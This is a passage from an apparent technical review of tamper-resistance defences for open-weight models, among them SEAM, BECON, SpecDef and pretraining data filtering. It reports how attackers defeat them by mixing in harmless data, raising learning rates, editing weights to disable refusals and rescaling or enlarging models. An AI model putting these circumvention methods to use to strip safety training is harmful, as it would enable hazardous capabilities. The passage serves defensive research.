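An attacker's obvious response to a self-destructing model is to train on harmless data at the same time. If the harmless data has weight $\lambda$, each step follows $-(g_h + \lambda g_b)$. In the two-weight example, setting $\lambda = 1$ changes the model's weights by $(-0.2, 0)$, and both losses fall by 0.2. The harmful loss falls by less than the 0.5 from a step on harmful data alone, but the model no longer gets worse at other things.

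Suppose that the attacker uses just enough harmless data to keep the harmless loss constant. The harmful loss then falls at

$$1 - \rho^2$$

times its original speed, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients. A cosine of $-0.6$ leaves the attacker 64 per cent of the original speed, a cosine of $-0.9$ leaves 19 per cent, and a cosine of $-0.99$ leaves 2 per cent.

A genetic correlation slows a trait's evolution in the same way when stabilising selection holds a second trait fixed. The formula gives the first trait's autonomy, which is its conditional evolvability as a share of its evolvability. The 19 per cent matches the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9. Only a perfect correlation stops the trait from evolving. Similarly, a self-destructing model will only delay an attacker who has some harmless data, unless the gradients are almost exactly opposed.

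The calculation assumes plain gradient descent and a single measure of ability. Having to preserve many separate abilities may slow an attacker further. The calculation also treats the gradients as fixed, although they change as the weights move. SEAM trains the gradients to oppose each other at and near the weights the developer releases, but Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing keeps them opposed afterwards. *Safety Anchor* also argues that large models contain so much redundancy that attackers can easily find other internal pathways to harmful behaviour.

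Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against several forms of this objection. They first mixed harmful examples into harmless data and trained on the mixture at a learning rate of 0.00005.

| Harmful share of the data | Undefended: harmfulness | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| 1% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 51.2 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 50.9 | 9.1 | 50.7 |
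| 20% | 76.6 | 9.5 | 50.8 |

The harmless data prevented the collapse completely. At a harmful share of 20 per cent, the model's ability was almost the same as before the attack (50.9). SEAM still kept harmfulness much lower than in the undefended model, but by resisting the harmful data, as earlier defences are meant to, rather than by self-destructing. Harmfulness rose with the harmful share and was just below the threshold of 10 at 20 per cent, the highest share tested.

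Next, they trained on harmful data with an added loss term for harmless data. Raising the weight of this term from 0 to 0.2 increased harmfulness from 3.1 to 9.4 and ability from 42.7 to 44.6, both of which favour the attacker. They tried no higher weight, but in the two-weight example, keeping the harmless loss constant requires a weight of 0.6. These tests may therefore have used too little harmless data to show what a determined attacker could achieve.

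The results for long attacks are more favourable to SEAM. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful data at very low learning rates for up to 50,000 steps, 200 times the length of the main attack.

| Learning rate | Steps | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
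| 0.000005 | 12,500 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 0.000005 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The longest runs produced useless models rather than the harmful and competent ones expected if the coupling had simply worn off. But an attacker can stop early. At the lower learning rate, harmfulness had risen to 9.9 by step 12,500, with ability at 39.2. Harmfulness may have risen further before the collapse, and more frequent measurements would show whether it did.

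Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, which they estimate cost about 50 times as much as the original attack. Its ability score rose only from 24.5 to 25.8 at best, and they conclude that full repair might cost as much as training from scratch. But an attacker doesn't need to repair the collapsed model. They can start again from the original download, and each failed attack loses them only the computing time it used.

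One attack on SEAM edits the weights directly to disable refusals, without fine-tuning. It worked on 98 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 99 per cent for the undefended model. SEAM is designed to make gradient descent on harmful data damage the model's other abilities, so an attacker who changes the weights in another way can avoid that damage. Further training on 500 more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36 per cent.

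These defences prepare only for training on example answers, so reinforcement learning is another route to harmful behaviour. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the existing defences compared with it lost all their protection within 50 training steps, while models with the new defence gave harmful answers 0.28 per cent of the time on average.

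### Collapse by accident

A defence that ruins a model during harmful fine-tuning could also ruin it for users with harmless aims. The risk is greatest for users whose data resembles the harmful examples used in the defence, such as a company that trains a model to recognise abusive messages or a laboratory that works with poisons.

In the closest test of this, Wang and colleagues trained adapters on helpful answers to 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. The SEAM model's ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and the share of safe requests it mistakenly refused fell from 16 to 8 per cent. It still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 90 per cent for the undefended model after the same training. This fits the two-weight example, in which harmless training moves the model away from harm.

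A few harmful examples in a large dataset do not seem to trigger a collapse either. In the experiment with mixed data, the model kept its ability even when a fifth of the examples were harmful. This tolerance helps customers whose datasets are badly cleaned, but it also lets an attacker avoid the collapse by adding harmless data. If a developer made the collapse easier to trigger, it would affect more customers as well as more attackers.

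The learning rate could matter as well. In the mixed-data experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on purely harmless examples at a learning rate of 0.00005. Harmful data lowered the model's ability by about 8 points at that rate, whereas the full collapse came at 0.0001. A harmless run at the higher rate would help show whether the collapse depends only on the data's content or partly on the size of the steps.

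An accidental collapse would at least be easy to notice, because the model would write nonsense, and the user could start again from the original weights. A partial loss would be harder to spot. After the weakest attack in the main series, the SEAM model's ability had dropped by only about 3 points.

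## Slowing fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss

SEAM and CTRAP aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model. Other defences aim to slow the fine-tuning by giving the loss a shape on which gradient descent makes little progress. Some of these target harmful data and try not to affect other training, but SpecDef, which had the largest effect in tests, disrupts training on every kind of data.

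### The condition number

The curvature of a loss usually differs from one direction to another. The condition number, $\kappa$, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a perfectly round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

Plain gradient descent has to use one learning rate, $\eta$, for flat and sharp directions alike. If the curvatures of a quadratic loss run from $m$ to $M$, the best fixed compromise is $\eta = 2/(M+m)$. Each step then multiplies the size of the error in both the flattest and the sharpest direction by

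$$\frac{M-m}{M+m} = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}.$$

Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, makes the rate depend on $\sqrt{\kappa}$ instead. The table shows approximately how many steps it takes to cut the error to a hundredth.

| Condition number | Plain gradient descent | With the best momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 7 |
| 100 | 230 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 73 |

A high condition number slows training only when the model has something to learn in the flat directions. If $\kappa$ is 1,000 but all of the error lies in the sharpest direction, a learning rate of $1/M$ removes it in one step. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the standard theoretical result behind these defences is an upper limit on the remaining error, so it guarantees fast training when $\kappa$ is low but does not guarantee slow training when $\kappa$ is high.

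### Slowing one task but not another

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to raise the condition number for a harmful task while keeping it low for the model's original task. They assume the attacker uses linear probing, a common shortcut that freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features.

In the simplest case, the network is a single matrix, $\theta$, that turns inputs into features. With a squared-error loss, the curvature that the attacker's classifier meets is, up to a constant factor,

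$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\, \theta,$$

where $K_H$ is a table of how the harmful task's inputs vary and covary. The original task has its own table, $K_P$, and its own curvature, $H_P(\theta)$. The defender then minimises

$$R_{ill}\big(H_H(\theta)\big) + R_{well}\big(H_P(\theta)\big) + L_P(\omega, \theta).$$

$R_{ill}$ falls as the condition number for the harmful task rises. $R_{well}$ falls as the curvatures for the original task become more equal. $L_P$ is the model's loss on the original task, using the classifier $\omega$. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough steps to reduce $R_{ill}$ alone raise the condition number for the harmful task, and that small enough steps to reduce $R_{well}$ alone lower it for the original task. The proof does not cover reducing all three terms together.

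Suppose the inputs have two features, with variances 1 and 4 in the original task and 4 and 1 in the harmful task. The condition number is 4 in both tasks. If $\theta$ doubles the first feature, that feature's variance quadruples in both tasks.

| | Original task: variances | Original task: $\kappa$ and steps | Harmful task: variances | Harmful task: $\kappa$ and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 4 | 4, about 9 steps | 4 and 1 | 4, about 9 steps |
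| After | 4 and 4 | 1, one step | 16 and 1 | 16, about 37 steps |

This is directional adaptation in miniature, with the harmful task four times as slow to learn and the original task faster than before.

The method depends on the harmful and original inputs differing in how their variance is spread across directions. Let $r$ be the largest ratio of the harmful data's variance to the original data's variance in any direction, divided by the smallest such ratio. The harmful condition number can be at most $r$ times the original one, whatever $\theta$ the defender chooses. In the example $r$ is 16, so the defender has reached the limit. Zheng and colleagues make the same point in terms of the angles between the directions in which the two datasets vary.

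The formula for the curvature does not include the labels, so if two tasks use the same inputs, $r$ is 1 and their condition numbers are equal for every $\theta$. This linear method therefore could not have separated profession from gender in Henderson and colleagues' biographies, because both labels belong to the same texts. A harmful answer and a refusal can likewise follow the same request. The curvature of a language model's loss depends on more than the request, so this limit does not apply exactly, but when harmful and wanted data look alike, a defender has less scope to slow fine-tuning on one without slowing it on the other.

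The linear defence also leaves the information in the features intact. As long as $\theta$ is invertible, the best possible classifier for the harmful task is as accurate as before, and gradient descent only takes longer to find it.

### IMMA and the image experiments

Two of the same researchers had already tried to protect image generators in *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023). They wanted to stop people from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open-weight text-to-image model, to copy an artist's style or restore sexual content that a developer had removed. IMMA works much like MLAC, with generating the unwanted images as the harmful task. To save computation, it simulates one adaptation step per round, starting from the previous round's result, and changes only the layers that combine text with image information.

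Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA with eight artistic styles and ten kinds of object. They immunized each model with 20 images and then simulated an attack with 20 others. IMMA made the images generated after the attack less like the target. But its basic objective contains only the unwanted concept, so it doesn't reward the model for staying adaptable to other concepts.

Zheng and colleagues included IMMA in their later experiments. In the first of these, a linear model used 79 features of houses to predict lot size, the original task, and sale price, the "harmful" one. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplied the two condition numbers, relative to using the inputs directly.

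| Method | Harmful task | Original task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the harmful condition number only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimising both condition numbers directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 |

The first method made the harmful task harder than any other method did, but it made the original task almost as hard. Only the last two were clearly directional, and direct optimisation achieved its ratio almost entirely by making the original task easier, which does little to stop an attacker. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, the new method succeeded for all 90 pairs of tasks, direct optimisation for 58 and IMMA for one.

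The researchers then applied the method to two image classifiers with nonlinear layers, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), though their theory covers only linear models. The original task was classifying images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. As stand-ins for harmful tasks, they used recognising car models and guessing the country where someone took a photograph.

| Model and harmful task | Harmful condition number, multiplied by | Original condition number, multiplied by | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
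|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

A linear classifier for cars learned more slowly on the immunized networks than on networks produced by any other method. The effect was modest in ResNet18, where a condition number 2.4 times as high would mean roughly 2.4 times as many steps of plain gradient descent.

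These models had already learned ImageNet, so this experiment, like the one with MLAC, did not measure how easily they learn new, harmless tasks. The attacker also trained only a classifier on top of the network, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the network itself.

### Flat regions in language models

Computing the full curvature of a large language model takes too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues' method does not scale directly. Nguyen and colleagues built a version that needs less computation, BECON, the defence they put into Llama-2-7B. It divides a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. The squared length of each gradient is a rough measure of curvature. Training makes the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter, which tends to raise the condition number.

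BECON is also designed to put the released model on a plateau, where the harmful loss has little slope. Like Booster, it penalises the fall in harmful loss from one small simulated step. Nguyen and colleagues justify the combination with a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after a given number of steps. The bound is higher when the condition number is large and the gradients at those steps are small. The bound assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training on all the data at every step.

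The plateau seems to do most of the work. In the simulated fine-tuning service, the researchers tested the two parts separately.

| Defence | Harmful answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the condition-number terms | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| With the plateau term | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% | 15.4% |

Mathematics performance improved in every defended version, so the defence did not work by slowing all training in this setting. The condition-number terms had little effect on their own but reduced harmful answers by almost two thirds when added to the plateau.

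On a plateau where the slope is ten times gentler, an attacker can cover the same distance by using a learning rate ten times as high, if the curvature allows it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore argue that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work. Nguyen and colleagues' open-weight tests fit this argument. The researchers trained adapters on harmful examples alone at six learning rates, and the table gives the share of harmful answers at four of them.

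| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.00005 | 56.1% | 9.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.0001 | 55.8% | 54.5% | 47.9% |
| 0.001 | 54.9% | 56.1% | 54.5% |

BECON gave nearly perfect protection at the lowest rate shown, but lost much of it at a rate five times as high. At the highest rate, models with any of the three defences were about equally harmful. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

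They also combined BECON with NPO, a method that trains a model away from its original answers on hazardous material, and tested the combination on WMDP-bio. After three passes of retraining, a Zephyr-7B model with NPO alone went from 26 to 51 per cent correct, while the model with both NPO and BECON stayed at 26. After retraining on 60 examples, the model with NPO alone scored 63 per cent and the one with both scored 36. Both attacks were short, so the results do not show how long BECON's advantage lasts.

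### SpecDef: the same outputs with a much sharper loss

SpecDef (spectral deformation), by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, changes some of the model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but the curvature of the loss becomes extremely high. It needs no harmful examples and no training.

A toy model with three weights shows how this is possible. Its first output is $uv$, which is already almost right at 1. Its second output is $w$, which fine-tuning has to move from 0 to 1. The loss is

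$$\tfrac12(1-uv)^2 + \tfrac12(1-w)^2.$$

With $u = v = 1$, the largest curvature is 2, and a learning rate of 0.5 brings $w$ within 1 per cent of its target in seven steps. If $u$ is 1,000 and $v$ is 0.001, both outputs are the same as before, but the largest curvature is about 1,000,000. The learning rate must then stay below 0.000002, so $w$ needs more than 2.3 million steps. At any higher rate, the small error in the first output grows with every step and ruins the model.

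The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix times factors that depend on the rest of the network. To raise this lower bound, they multiply the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a number $\alpha$, then make another change that cancels the effect on the outputs. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, treating ten layers takes less than 15 seconds.

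The multiplier has to be high enough that no learning rate works for the attacker. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001, because the updates are too small to matter. If the sharpened loss makes every higher rate unstable, ordinary fine-tuning fails at any learning rate.

With $\alpha$ set to 1,000, 100,000 or a billion, scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point. However, quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, immediately made SpecDef models numerically unstable. The researchers tried quantization as an attack, but many people quantize open-weight models for harmless reasons.

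### Results on language and image models

The main test was relearning hazardous biology, with the same threshold as in the team's TAR results, 60 per cent on WMDP-bio. The other defences suppress or remove the knowledge without making the loss extremely sharp. They include ELM, RMU, NPO, a variant of NPO that seeks a flat region of the loss (NPO-SAM), and GradDiff, which raises the loss on hazardous text while training on harmless text. One model, with 6.9 billion weights, was pretrained on data from which its developers had filtered most of the hazardous material. The other models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

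| Defence | Score before | Steps at rate 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | more than 510 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | more than 510 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | more than 510 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | more than 510 | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | not tested | more than 510 | 126 |
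| ELM with SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 10,000 | 20% | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

At the highest learning rate, every suppression method in the table failed within 63 steps on average. Seeking a flat region of the loss helped NPO only a little. The filtered model lasted longest of those that reached the threshold, but it is a different model, so the comparison is loose. The SpecDef model never relearned the material. Its runs collapsed, meaning that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, doubled. They ended with scores of about 20 per cent, which is below chance.

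SpecDef needed a higher multiplier against fine-tuning on harmful answers, and a multiplier that was too low helped the attacker. The table gives the average number of steps before runs on Llama-3.1-8B either passed a harmfulness of 0.6 or collapsed, with the average final harmfulness in brackets.

| Learning rate | No defence | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 | $\alpha$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
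| 0.000001 | 293 (0.62) | 33 (0.67) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.04) |
| 0.00001 | 63 (0.65) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.27) | 10 (0.03) |
| 0.00003 | 40 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) | 10 (0.16) | 10 (0.03) |

At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the attack from 293 steps to 33, and the models ended up slightly more harmful than without a defence. Each figure for a defended model comes from three runs, at least one of which collapsed, but an attacker can discard collapsed runs and keep any that did not collapse. All three runs collapsed at every learning rate only when the multiplier was a million.

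The 20-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Without a defence, an attacker training adapters at a learning rate of 0.0001 needed 580 steps to reach the target score. With a multiplier of 1,000, the attacker needed only about 16. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run collapsed at the three learning rates tested. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain that a sharper loss also produces larger gradients, which speed up training if the steps stay stable. Developers who use SpecDef therefore have to test the multiplier on each model, because one that is too low can speed up the attack.

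Optimizers that use curvature did not overcome the defence at high multipliers. Sophia caused a collapse at a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian, which estimates the curvature for each weight, caused one at 10,000. With Muon, the model still relearned the biology at 1,000, in fewer steps than the undefended model, but collapsed at 100,000.

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers started from a version whose developers had removed its ability to produce nudity, then trained adapters to restore that ability.

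| Model | Nudity detections | Images with nudity, out of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 346 | 205 |
| Nudity removed | 59 | 32 |
| Nudity removed, then retrained | 311 | 119 |
| With IMMA, then retrained | 128 | 62 |
| With SpecDef, then retrained | 0 | 0 |

IMMA gave partial protection here, but in another test it let Van Gogh's style return within ten passes over the data, while SpecDef kept it out for all 50. A model that produces only ruined images would also score zero, and the researchers count such collapse as success, so a count of zero does not mean that the retrained model still works.

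SpecDef impedes harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation. A hospital that fine-tuned a SpecDef model on radiology reports would see it collapse, just as an attacker would.

### The cost of undoing it

The lock also has a price at which it opens. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training at a cost that grows linearly with model size. If the attacker is willing to train a model $k$ times as large, the defender's multiplier $\alpha$ shrinks in effect to

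$$\alpha^{1/k}.$$

A multiplier of a million is then equivalent to one of only 1,000 against an attacker who doubles the model's size, and 100 against one who triples it. The defender has to square the multiplier to make the attacker double $k$.

The researchers measured what it takes to undo the defence on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which has 360 million weights and, when undefended, loses its refusals within ten fine-tuning steps. Applying SpecDef to all of its layers enlarged it to 876 million weights. Undoing the defence then meant enlarging the model further, by about 4 times for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. With the ten-million multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so 100 steps take less than 13 minutes. The same increases would be a real obstacle for an attacker with one graphics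 card and a model of 20 billion weights, but not for a well-funded group.

The theorem covers defences that leave the outputs unchanged and slow training by raising the curvature. It assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not amplify signals much. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, and the attacker can counteract the defender's changes to them. The condition-number terms in BECON and in Zheng and colleagues' method also act through the weights, so an attacker could respond to them in the same way.

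Rosati, Zeng and colleagues claim more broadly that the attack works against any defence designed to maximise training time on harmful data, though they argue for part of this claim without proving it. Bad minima that could trap fine-tuning are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. Moving the weights far from any harmful solution is also difficult, because pretrained weights already lie close to solutions for many tasks, and earlier attempts did not work.

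Defences that do not depend on the speed of training fall outside the theorem, so whether they work has to be tested in another way. SEAM's opposing gradients are meant to make successful harmful training damage the model, however long it takes. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a design that blocks the gradients from harmful examples while the model continues to learn from safe ones. This can remain effective if it blocks every harmful example, but it fails when some get through. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking outside training, at encryption and at hardware that verifies what it runs.

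### Guarantees for a chosen kind of data

Raising the curvature only in the directions that harmful data uses could remedy SpecDef's lack of direction. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up this idea in July 2026 in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. A distribution here is a kind of data, such as texts on hazardous biology. A finite-sample guarantee holds for a stated, limited number of examples, which matters because a defender never has all the data an attacker might use.

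The guarantee concerns how slowly training converges, and it applies only to certain attackers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) describes both this work and SpecDef as changing the curvature without changing the model's outputs, with guarantees that hold under specified assumptions about the attack. It defines an attack by the weights trained, the optimizer, the step-size rule and the data sampling. A guarantee for one attack need not hold for another. The limit theorem for SpecDef describes an attacker who first rewrites the model, and a guarantee that assumes fine-tuning starts from the released weights would not apply to that attacker.

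Selectivity is also limited, much as it is in Zheng and colleagues' linear case. An invertible linear rewriting of the weights transforms the curvature for harmful data and for wanted data in the same way, so at any given point it can raise the ratio of the two condition numbers only as far as the difference between the original curvatures allows. Virology research and weapons-related virology probably differ much less than virology and poetry, which leaves less room to slow fine-tuning on one without slowing it on the other.

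Attackers can also rewrite a model's weights without changing its outputs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did this to a small BERT model from which they had removed a task. In the one pair of runs they compared, relearning the task then took 25 steps instead of 280. Similar rewriting changes how quickly models with filtered pretraining data relearn. A guarantee against such an attacker has to hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that the attacker can reach, not just for the version the developer released.

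## Leaving harmful knowledge out of pretraining

The defences described so far act on a model after pretraining, when it may already contain a good deal of hazardous knowledge. A developer can instead remove hazardous material from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for hazardous biology and found that its models withstood far more harmful fine-tuning than models with other defences. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues have since argued that the absence of knowledge does not by itself limit how fast a model can learn it, and that some of the measured resistance depends on the scaling of the weights.

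### The filter and the models

The filter works in two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. To build the blocklist, a language model extracted technical terms that rarely occur in general text, using 15,231 papers on subjects related to biological weapons. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. The first stage flags fewer than 10 per cent of documents, so even the most demanding version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to train a model.

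O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included many scientific papers. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the web documents and 9 per cent of the later ones. Their weak filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the later text, where it removed about 5 per cent. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

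O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-bio, a test on which it is easy to score well without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone. The researchers therefore dropped those 405 questions from one version of the test. In another version, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

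| Pretraining data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The experiment compares them with an unfiltered model that itself had only limited knowledge of hazardous biology, judging by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score of 64.6 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions.

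### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice using adapters. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had.

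The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This difference fits the elasticity account of Ji and colleagues, since a filtered model has little hazardous knowledge to return to.

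The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not much computation. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP training texts and test questions together cost over $200,000 to make, but many of the texts are published papers. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training data.

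The test ended at 10,000 steps, and all four runs used the same learning rate. A higher rate could greatly reduce the number of steps needed, as it did for the filtered model that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could easily answer given the abstract of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. A novice, however, might need a model to explain it.

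They also tried to go further than leaving knowledge out, by adding texts with false information about hazardous biology to the last stage of pretraining. This slightly slowed fine-tuning attacks on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the models' hazardous-knowledge scores. The false texts may have familiarised the models with the subject enough to improve their guesses.

### Wanted adaptation and nearby science

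Filtering is likely to be directional because learning a new legitimate task depends mostly on general abilities, such as understanding language and following an argument, and the filter keeps the data that teaches them. Learning hazardous biology requires many specific facts that are missing from the model's pretraining data. Unlike SpecDef, filtering is also not designed to slow training itself.

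One check by O'Brien and colleagues comes close to measuring how easily filtered models learn new tasks, though they did not set out to measure this. To make sure the models were familiar with multiple-choice tests, they fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Scores changed most on a test of predicting a passage's last word, rising from 51.9 to 61.6 per cent for the unfiltered model and from 54.1 to 61.7 per cent for the weakly filtered one. Hazardous knowledge rose by about 2 points in both. In this one comparison, harmless training worked about equally well with and without the filter.

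The blocklist also catches legitimate biology, because it includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies" that are common in ordinary medical writing. In two labelled test sets, only 58 and 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about the hazardous subjects, and the share in real web text is probably much lower. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed 0.94 per cent of the web documents instead of 8.42 per cent. By that standard, about nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were harmless.

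General benchmarks barely show this loss because few of their questions cover the missing subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous material. That test therefore doesn't measure the loss for virologists and geneticists, the legitimate users who could lose the most.

Fine-tuning would not easily make up the loss either. The attack data consisted of scientific papers, and a vaccine laboratory teaching the model virology would train it on many of the same papers, so it would meet whatever resistance the attacker meets. Filtering can make virology harder to learn than law or radiology, but it can do little to make weapons research harder to learn than vaccine research.

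Casper and colleagues list other reasons for caution. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering for narrow scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely related to useful ones, such as attacking computer systems and defending them. Larger models that learn more from each example may also need more extensive filtering.

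### No information, one step to relearn

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use a model with a single weight to prove that a model with no information about a task does not always take a long time to learn it.

The input $X$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the right answer $Y$ equals $X$. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then always zero, so knowing it does not reduce uncertainty about $Y$, which means the mutual information between the output and $Y$ is zero.

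Since $X^2$ is always 1, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

The gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then right every time.

Perfect filtering could produce such a model. If the developer sets $a$ to zero and trains the other weights only on safe data, no weight contains any information about the harmful examples. The model still relearns quickly because its input already contains the one feature it needs. Similarly, a filtered language model might lack the facts about a pathogen but know the general biology that makes those facts easy to learn.

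The number of steps also depends on scale. Suppose the output is $saX$, where $s$ is a fixed number. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining error by

$$1 - \eta s^2.$$

If $\eta$ and $s$ are both 1, one step removes the whole error. If $s$ is 0.1, each step multiplies the error by 0.99, so it takes 459 steps to fall below 1 per cent. Both models output zero for every input at release, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. As with a flattened loss, an attacker can cancel the difference by raising the learning rate, here a hundredfold.

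The team found the same pattern when they trained part of a news classifier on top of Pythia-160M, a frozen language model with 160 million weights. They released it at 14 scales, always with identical outputs that contained no information about the right answers. At full scale, the classifier typically passed 70 per cent accuracy after one training step. At a fiftieth of that scale it took about 306 steps, and at slightly smaller scales it did not pass 70 per cent within 500 steps.

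In a model that has seen harmful data, relearning time can also vary independently of how much information the model retains. In another of the team's examples, a model trains on one harmful example and then on many safe ones, each of which shrinks the harmful example's effect. The final weight may be tiny, but its sign still gives the harmful answer exactly. Moving the harmful example earlier or later in training changes how long relearning takes but not how much information the weight contains.

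These examples rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't show that real filtered models relearn quickly, because learning a single number is different from learning thousands of separate facts. However fast a filtered model trains, it can't reliably answer questions about unrelated facts until someone supplies them. Filtering can set a minimum for what Henderson and colleagues called the attacker's data cost, even if it sets none for the compute cost. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' expectation that data would be the main obstacle.

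### Rescaling the filtered models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues then tested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Before fine-tuning, they multiplied some of a model's weights by a constant and divided matching weights by the same constant, which left the outputs unchanged. This reparameterization needs no data and takes one pass over the affected weights.

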